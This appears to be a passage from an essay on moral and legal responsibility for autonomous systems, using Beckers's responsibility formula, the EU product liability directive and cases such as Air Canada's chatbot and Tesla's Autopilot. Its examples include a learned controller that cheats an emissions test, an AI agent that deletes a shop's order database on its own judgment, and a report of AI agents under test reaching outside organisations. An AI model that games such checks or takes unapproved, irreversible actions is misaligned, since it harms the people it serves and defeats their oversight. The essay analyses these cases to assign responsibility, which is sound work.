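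### The Volkswagen case

Fritz and Brandt worry that calling machines moral agents hides the people behind them. They test this on the Volkswagen diesel scandal. The engine's control unit used sensor readings, such as wheel movement and engine speed, to detect when the car was undergoing an emissions test. It then adjusted the exhaust cleaning so the car would pass. When the test ended, it returned to settings that let more pollution through.

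Fritz and Brandt find that the control unit is not a moral agent by Floridi and Sanders's criteria. It is interactive, since certain inputs lead to certain outputs, but it does nothing observable without an input and never changes its own rules. They think a unit that used machine learning to find its own way of passing the test would qualify. They object that someone who looked only at that machine would leave out the manufacturer and the supplier, and so could no longer ask who was responsible. They also fear that designers and users would be blamed too little and have less reason to be careful.

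Fritz and Brandt prefer a model by Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio, which separates three contributions to the deception. The managers wanted the car to pass the test, the supplier built a device for that purpose, and the device made the car pass. Only the managers and the supplier had intentions, so only they can be responsible. Fritz and Brandt would not call even the device's causal contribution "agency", and suggest "factor" instead. They are equally critical of Peter-Paul Verbeek, who attributes moral agency to people and technology in combination. They reply that the interaction between people and technology is not *selbstursprünglich*, the adjective behind "self-originality", because it results from the human ability to reflect, decide and act freely.

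The actual control unit is a weak example of the danger they describe. It fails both the combined test and Floridi and Sanders's test, and its makers knew that people could misuse it. The learning version is a better example. Suppose Volkswagen's managers had told engineers to train a unit to pass the emissions test by any means, and it had learned to cheat. The unit might then count as a moral actor under the combined test, since nobody planned the cheating. The managers would still be to blame if they suspected that the unit might cheat and did not check. Excusing them would require Sparrow's false principle that if an act originates in one agent, nobody else can be responsible for it.

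The worry is therefore about how people will use the label. The experiments by Lima and colleagues are mildly reassuring, but their participants had no stake in the result, whereas a company's lawyers have a strong reason to blame the machine.

### One accident, several people

To keep track of everyone involved, Porter and colleagues distinguish four ways in which the sentence "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O" can be true. A may have caused O, had a task or duty concerning it, be legally liable for it, or be morally responsible for it. They also divide moral responsibility into two kinds. An occurrence is *attributable* to people if they helped to cause it, could realistically have chosen otherwise, and could reasonably have foreseen it. They are also *accountable* for it, meaning that they deserve blame, if they fell short of a duty or a standard of care.

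This use of "accountable" is stricter than that of Floridi and Sanders, who apply the word to machines. Porter and colleagues hold that AI systems can cause harm and have tasks, but cannot have moral duties or deserve blame, because they cannot choose to act otherwise.

The paper's own example is a crewless cargo ship that loses contact with its remote operator and collides with another ship, killing some of the other ship's crew. Salt has covered the cargo ship's cameras, and its software fails to recognise the other ship in time. The operator could not send a command without a connection, so the failure to change course is not attributable to him. He might still be accountable if he could have warned the other crew and did not.

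The same method works for the learning delivery robot. Recall that the route past the school takes 20 minutes and the back lane takes 23. In March the robot switches to the school route, and in May it knocks down a man who is leaving a newsagent's and breaks his wrist. Suppose that these were the people involved:

| | What they knew | What they could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, who wrote the learning software | In tests, one robot in five learned to prefer a dangerous street | What the software rewards, which was only fast and punctual delivery |
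| Operator, a firm that runs the robot | Its logs showed the switch in March | The map, on which it could block any street |
| Owner, a pharmacy | Nothing about routes, but a mother had emailed about a near miss and nobody opened the message | The delivery deadline, which it had cut from 30 minutes to 22 |
| Remote supervisor, employed by the operator | An alarm appeared half a second before the collision | Nothing in the time available |

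All of them except the supervisor helped to cause the accident. The pharmacy's new deadline made the lane too slow, the software learned to meet the deadline, and the operator left the street open. The supervisor was supposed to stop the robot, but she had only half a second, which is too little time, so the injury is not attributable to her. If she then failed to call an ambulance, she would be accountable for that.

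The operator is the most clearly responsible. It had the logs and could have blocked the street in a minute, and a firm that runs robots near a school should read its logs. The developer could have made the software avoid dangerous streets, or at least warned customers that tight deadlines might send robots down them. The pharmacy had no reason to guess that a deadline could change the route, but it should have read its email. Each of the three organisations had part of the knowledge needed to prevent the accident, and each can truthfully say that it didn't know everything. Since one party's ignorance may be another's fault, it is better to ask who had a duty to pass information on than to treat this as a responsibility gap.

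### How responsible is each of them?

A formal definition by Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, makes it possible to compare them. An agent who does *a* is responsible for an outcome *O* if

1. *a* caused *O*; and
2. the agent believed that some other available action *b* would have made *O* less probable, or would have left *O* equally probable while making it less probable that the agent caused it.

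The second half of the second condition covers cases such as a firing squad. Each member may be certain that the prisoner will die even if he himself does not shoot, so holding fire would not make the death less probable. If that were an excuse, nobody in the squad would be responsible. Beckers holds that each member is responsible because he could have avoided causing the death, and doing so would not have made it more probable.

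The word "cause" also needs a careful definition. If two assassins shoot a man through the heart at the same moment, he would still have died if only one of them had fired. Beckers therefore begins with a standard test from legal theory, on which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the effect. Each shot passes, since it was enough by itself. But the test can also count the first assassin's *not* shooting as a cause of death, if his bullet would have felled the victim before the second assassin's bullet reached him. To exclude such results, Beckers also requires that at least one alternative action would not have led to the outcome by the same causal path or part of it.

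Responsibility then comes in degrees. Let *b* be the option that the agent believes would make *O* least probable, with ties going to the option least likely to cause it. The degree of responsibility is

*d* = [Pr(*O* if *a*) − Pr(*O* if *b*)] + *α* × [Pr(*a* causes *O*) − Pr(*b* causes *O*)],

where the second bracket counts as zero if it is negative. The number *α* expresses how much causing the outcome matters in addition to making it more probable. Beckers does not fix its value, and the figures below set it to zero for simplicity.

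Let *O* be the event that the pharmacy's deliveries injure at least one pedestrian in a year. The rates used earlier were 3 injuries per 100,000 trips past the school and 0.5 per 100,000 down the lane. At those rates, a robot that makes 6,000 trips a year has a 16.5 per cent chance of injuring someone if it always passes the school and a 3.0 per cent chance if it always takes the lane. The developer believes one robot in five will learn the school route, so its estimate is 0.2 × 16.5 + 0.8 × 3.0, or about 5.7 per cent. The pharmacy believes the robot takes the lane whatever the deadline is, so its estimate is 3.0 per cent.

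| Party | What it did | Its estimate of the risk | Its estimate for the safer option | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Rewarded only fast, punctual delivery | 5.7% | 3.0% | 0.027 |
| Operator | Left the street open | 16.5% | 3.0% | 0.135 |
| Owner | Kept the 22-minute deadline | 3.0% | 3.0% | 0 |

The operator's degree of responsibility is five times the developer's, mainly because the operator knew which route this robot had learned. A high degree for the operator does not lower anyone else's, because the degrees are not shares of a fixed total.

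It is hard to accept that the pharmacy, as owner, has zero responsibility. The definition gives this result because it uses agents' actual beliefs, so a pharmacy can avoid responsibility by leaving its email unopened. A natural fix is to use the beliefs the pharmacy ought to have had. Suppose that, had it read the mother's message, the pharmacy would have learned that the robot was using the school route and thought there was an even chance that a longer deadline would move the robot back to the lane. On those beliefs, the risk with the longer deadline would be about 9.7 per cent, and the pharmacy's degree of responsibility would rise from 0 to about 0.068.

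The developer's figure is also misleading, because its decision affected every robot it sold. If 500 of them work under similar conditions, the decision leads to about 15 extra injuries a year, compared with 0.15 for the operator's decision about one robot. Letting *O* be the event that at least one of the 500 robots injures somebody would not capture this, because that event is almost certain even if all of them take the safer route, when 15 injuries would still be expected. The developer's decision would then make almost no difference to the probability of *O*, so the definition would assign it almost no responsibility. The definition gives sensible results only for an outcome narrow enough that one decision can make a difference to it, such as the injury to this man.

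The degree of responsibility also depends on which options count as available. If the pharmacy could have stopped delivering altogether, its safest option had no risk, and its degree is 0.030 by its own beliefs. If the only alternative was a van, at 2 injuries per 100,000 trips, switching would have raised the risk to 11.3 per cent, so the pharmacy is not responsible. Beckers leaves the drawbacks of each option, and therefore blame, for further work. Those drawbacks differ here because the operator could have blocked the street in a minute, whereas ending deliveries might have left sick people without medicine.

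Beckers intends the definition to apply to AI systems too, and assumes that a system controls whatever its program does when it runs correctly. A robot that estimated the chance of injury on each route and chose the more dangerous one could therefore be responsible under this definition, though Porter and colleagues would disagree. The robot in this example makes no such estimate, so it is not responsible on either account.

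### When the system is software

Matthias included software agents among his examples in 2004. He noted that such an agent acts out of its creator's sight, and that the creator may not learn of a fault until long afterwards. Nobody can easily supervise each action of a language-model agent that works unattended for hours, so the decisions people make before it starts matter more.

Suppose the online shop's agent runs short of disk space and deletes the order database because it concluded from its notes that the files were old copies. Nobody told it to do this, and the owner was asleep. By the reasoning of the 2025 handbook chapter, the owner can still be responsible, because the owner could foresee that an agent with permission to delete files might delete the wrong ones. A backup would have cost very little. The firm that built the agent could have made it ask before deleting anything permanently.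 The developer of the underlying model is less responsible, unless it knew that the model tended to delete files without checking them and didn't tell its customers.

In other versions of the story, different people are responsible. If an attacker planted the instruction to delete the files, the attacker planned the harm and there is no responsibility gap, though the shop may still be at fault for leaving the agent exposed. If the developer had replaced the model the evening before, and the new version treated old notes less cautiously, the owner would have had no chance to learn how it behaved. An investigator would need the agent's notes, its commands and the model version to tell these cases apart. If nobody kept them, the shop's customers may never find out who was at fault.

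## Who is liable in law?

A court can decide who pays for the deleted orders even if investigators never find out who was at fault, and without asking whether the agent is a moral actor. It only needs a rule that connects the loss to a person or company, and such rules existed long before computers.

### Fault, strict liability and liability for others

Most claims for accidental harm depend on fault. An analysis by the California Legislature (2025) sets out that state's general rule, under which people are responsible for injuries they cause through "want of ordinary care or skill". In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand, deciding a case about a barge that had broken loose, expressed ordinary care as a formula. Someone is careless if they omit a precaution whose burden *B* is smaller than the probability of the harm *P* times the size of the loss *L*:

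*B* < *P* × *L*.

Sending the delivery robot down the back lane adds three minutes to each trip, or 300 hours over 6,000 trips a year. If an hour of the robot's time costs €4 and an average injury costs €30,000, using the lane costs €1,200 a year and prevents 0.15 injuries, which would have cost €4,500. The firm that operates the robot is therefore careless if it knows this and leaves the school route open.

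Under strict liability, the injured person does not have to prove that anyone was careless. If the firm had to pay for every injury, it could expect to pay €5,400 a year on the school route. On the lane it would pay €900 for injuries and €1,200 for the extra time, so it would choose the lane. The main difference from a fault rule is that the firm pays a pedestrian whom the robot hits in the lane. Under a fault rule she would get nothing, because the firm took reasonable care.

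Strict liability can therefore compensate people even where there is a responsibility gap. Staudacher and Nida-Rümelin (2020) make this point against Matthias in *Philosophische Überlegungen zur Verantwortung von KI*. They note that even if nobody can prove that anyone involved made a mistake, the law already has several forms of liability without fault.

An employer is also liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, however carefully it chose and supervised them. Lawyers call this vicarious liability. If a courier looks at his phone and cycles into a pedestrian, his firm has to pay, even though the careless act originates in the courier.

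This rule does not transfer easily to machines, because the employer is liable for a wrong that the employee committed, and a robot has no legal duties to breach. A court would have to ask whether the robot's behaviour would have been careless in a human courier. Teubner proposes giving software agents a limited legal status as assistants, so that the company using them would be liable for their wrongful decisions as it is for those of its staff.

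### Products that keep learning

The most important new law on the subject is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products. It replaces a directive from 1985 and covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. The original text had 9 December, which the Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) corrected. Each member state must write the rules into its own law.

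The new directive expressly counts software as a product, so it covers AI systems with or without a robot body. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or the law requires. In judging this, courts must consider how any ability to keep learning after the sale affects the product. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes.

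A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the sale, but the directive withdraws this defence when the defect comes from software, or from a missing safety update, within the manufacturer's control. The defence would otherwise suit makers of learning machines, whose products can become dangerous after they are sold. Control includes the ability to supply updates, so a developer that can still update the delivery robot will find it hard to escape liability by arguing that the robot had no preference for the school route until March. A developer that can no longer change the robot after selling it has a better case, although the claimant can reply that a robot able to learn such a habit was already defective when it was sold.

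Manufacturers can also plead that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. This defence gives more weight to unpredictability than any other provision in the directive. The standard is objective, so a manufacturer's own ignorance is not enough. The robot's developer could hardly use this defence, because its tests had shown that one robot in five learned to prefer a dangerous street.

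Claimants still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which is difficult if the evidence is inside a neural network. A court must therefore presume that the product was defective if

- the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence that the court has ordered it to produce;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage; or
- the damage came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use.

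If the product is defective and the damage is typical of such a defect, the court presumes the causal link as well. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect, the causal link or both, the court can also presume them, provided the claimant shows that they are likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

Suppose the care system had reached the market after the directive took effect, and the woman who lay on the kitchen floor for two hours sued its manufacturer. The system did not cause her fall, so she could claim only for the harm the delay added. It would help her that, when a product is meant to prevent damage, the court must take account of any failure to do so. She could ask for the system's notes, and if the company withheld them after a court order, the court would presume a defect. She would not have to show that anyone at the company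 was careless, or that the system understood what it was doing.

The online shop could not claim under the European Union's directive, which compensates only natural persons, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data that they do not use purely for their profession. An order database is professional data, so the shop would have to rely on its contract with the agent's supplier or on a claim based on fault.

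A second European law, the AI Liability Directive, would have made claims based on fault easier. The Commission proposed it in September 2022. It would have let courts request evidence from AI providers and, under certain conditions, presume that a fault had caused the damage, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would probably drop the plan, citing "no foreseeable agreement" among member states, according to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025). EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025) reports that the Official Journal published the formal withdrawal on 6 October 2025. Such claims therefore still fall under national law, which differs between countries.

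The debate resumed in 2026, after AI agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly reached outside organisations. Jahangir (2026) reports in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that several members of the European Parliament see a gap in the law, while Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner for technology, considers the existing AI Act sufficient. The new product directive would not help much in such a case, because the organisations are not natural persons and a model still in testing may never have reached the market.

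### Blaming the machine in court

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot answered that a passenger could book at full price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. This was wrong, and the correct rule was on another page of the site. Air Canada refused to refund the difference, and Moffatt took the claim to the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which handles small disputes.

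In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The words are the tribunal's, though press reports have often attributed them to the airline. The tribunal rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and the airline was responsible for everything on it. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and awarded about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

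The ruling does not bind other courts, and the sum was very small, but it is a good example of how little a court needs to know about a machine to decide who is liable. The tribunal did not ask how the chatbot had produced its answer or whether it had learned anything. It also did not use vicarious liability, because it found that the airline itself had been careless.

California has gone further and banned one version of the argument by statute. Under the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not plead that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". AB 316, the bill behind the section, became law in October 2025. The Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) calls it a "simple but powerful guardrail".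 The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition narrow and says some developers had already tried the defence.

The ban is narrow. It does not make anyone strictly liable, and defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. If the delivery robot worked in California, the pharmacy could not argue that the robot chose the school route by itself, but it could argue that no pharmacist would expect a shorter deadline to change a robot's route. A skilful lawyer might present the same facts either way, so the statute's effect will depend on how strictly judges separate autonomy from unforeseeability.

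The statute in effect rejects Sparrow's principle that nobody else can be responsible for what an autonomous agent does. It stops defendants from using an AI system's autonomy as an excuse, but leaves open the possibility that such a system can cause harm autonomously.

A case about Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, involved much larger sums. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and reached for it, and the car went straight through a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22 and standing beside the Chevrolet, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, suffered serious injuries. Tesla blamed McGee alone, because he had his foot on the accelerator and was not watching the road. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should not have let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed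 for, and that the company had exaggerated what the system could do.

On 1 August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67 per cent of the fault to McGee and 33 per cent to Tesla. It put the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million, so Tesla's share was about $43 million. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs and was not a defendant. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, bringing its total to about $243 million. Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

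The jury's percentages had to add up to 100, unlike the degrees of responsibility in Beckers's definition, so Tesla would have owed less if the jury had assigned McGee a larger share. This gives every defendant a reason to blame someone else. If the jury could have assigned a share to Autopilot, Tesla would have had a reason to blame its own software, and the plaintiffs could not have collected that share from anyone.

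### Bills in the United States Congress

On 19 November 2026 three members of the House of Representatives published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, a planned law on the most advanced AI models. The outline includes civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models, and states could adopt stronger protections (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A discussion draft followed about two weeks later. Hashim, Irwin and Ford report in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that it would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The draft has one Republican sponsor, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

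The word "unintended" matters because only an act that nobody planned can originate in the system itself. Sparrow would excuse the developer for such an act, but the draft makes the developer liable. The rule would probably apply if the shop's agent broke into a competitor's computers while looking for prices. It would be less likely to help the shop if the agent deleted the shop's own files, because the shop is the developer's customer and may not count as a third party.

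The case for such a rule is that strangers have no contract with the developer and cannot protect themselves, while the developer can test the model before release. The weakness is that the user may have been better placed to prevent the harm. For example, a shop that gives an agent all its passwords takes a risk the developer may not know about. If the developer has to pay regardless, the shop has less reason to be careful, unless the developer can recover part of the money from the shop.

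Other proposals differ mainly in what the victim has to prove. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue the developers of AI agents (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products, as the European directive does. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *New federal legislation proposes product liability standards for AI systems*, it would also apply to harm that occurred before its enactment. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, has written a model bill for American states that would impose strict liability for catastrophic harm. Victims would not have to prove negligence, a defect or the absence of human control. None of these proposals was law in early December 2026.

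### The electronic person

Under all these rules, a human being or a company is liable. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider whether the most sophisticated autonomous robots might, in the long run, themselves become "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they caused.

The reason was practical. When a learning machine causes damage, it may be impossible to show which of the researchers, designers, programmers, trainers or operators made the mistake. If the robot itself were liable, the victim would not have to identify who was at fault. Compensation would come from a fund that, as Staudacher and Nida-Rümelin explain, manufacturers, programmers, owners and users would pay into. The idea is less strange in law than it sounds, because companies are already legal persons that can own and owe money.

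Matthias went further in a book on machines as bearers of rights, proposing that some learning machines should be liable under both civil and criminal law. He set five conditions for this, including intentionality, responsiveness to reasons and desires about one's own desires. He thought that even a chess program met them within the narrow domain of chess, and argued that people can hardly describe its play without saying that it wants to protect its king.

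Staudacher and Nida-Rümelin reply that such language may be a figure of speech, as when we say that a thermostat "notices" the temperature. A chess computer can equally be described as a system that finds moves suited to a goal its makers gave it. They reject electronic persons because responsibility requires a degree of reason, freedom and autonomy. They do not expect machines to reach that degree in the foreseeable future, though they do not rule it out in the distant future.

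That is a good objection to Matthias's proposal, especially to criminal liability, which normally involves blame. It is weaker against Parliament's, because a legal person does not need a mind. A legislature can give legal personality to a foundation that consists of little more than a bank account and a set of governing rules.

A more damaging objection is that making robots legal persons could leave victims without full compensation. Suppose each of the 500 delivery robots were a separate legal person with €10,000 of its own. Together they would hold €5 million, while the 30 injuries they cause each year would cost about €900,000. But each victim could sue only the robot that hit her, so someone with a €30,000 injury would be left €20,000 short even though most of the other robots' money was unused. The manufacturer would not be liable for the claim. Pooling the money would solve this,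 but a pooled fund is a form of insurance, and the law can require the manufacturer or the operator to insure the robots without making them legal persons.

EU law does not recognise electronic persons. In 2018 more than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics signed an open letter against the idea, and the Commission never proposed it. Parliament itself dropped the idea in October 2020, when its resolution on civil liability stated that AI systems did not need legal personality.

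### Does it matter in law where behaviour begins?

Courts and legislatures have had little trouble separating the origin of an act from the duty to pay for the harm it causes. A dog's owner, the courier's firm, the maker of a learning robot and a defendant in California may all have to pay for behaviour that did not originate with them. A court can therefore find someone liable for harm caused by a system without denying that the system has self-originality.

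The facts behind self-originality still affect who is liable. A robot's ability to learn is relevant to whether it was defective, and the maker can lose a defence if it can still update the robot. If another firm substantially modifies the robot outside the maker's control and puts it back on the market, the European directive treats that firm as a manufacturer. So when a system's behaviour comes from its own history, liability tends to fall on whoever could have changed that history.

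Legal liability does not settle whether machines can be morally responsible. Courts look for defendants who can pay, and a parliament could vote to make machines "electronic persons" without changing anything about the machines. In maritime law, claimants can sue a ship, although nobody concludes that the ship is to blame.

A duty to pay is also poor evidence that the payer did wrong. The punitive damages against Tesla are better evidence, because Florida law allows them only for intentional misconduct or gross negligence. In awarding them, the jurors judged the company's conduct and did not have to form an opinion about the car.
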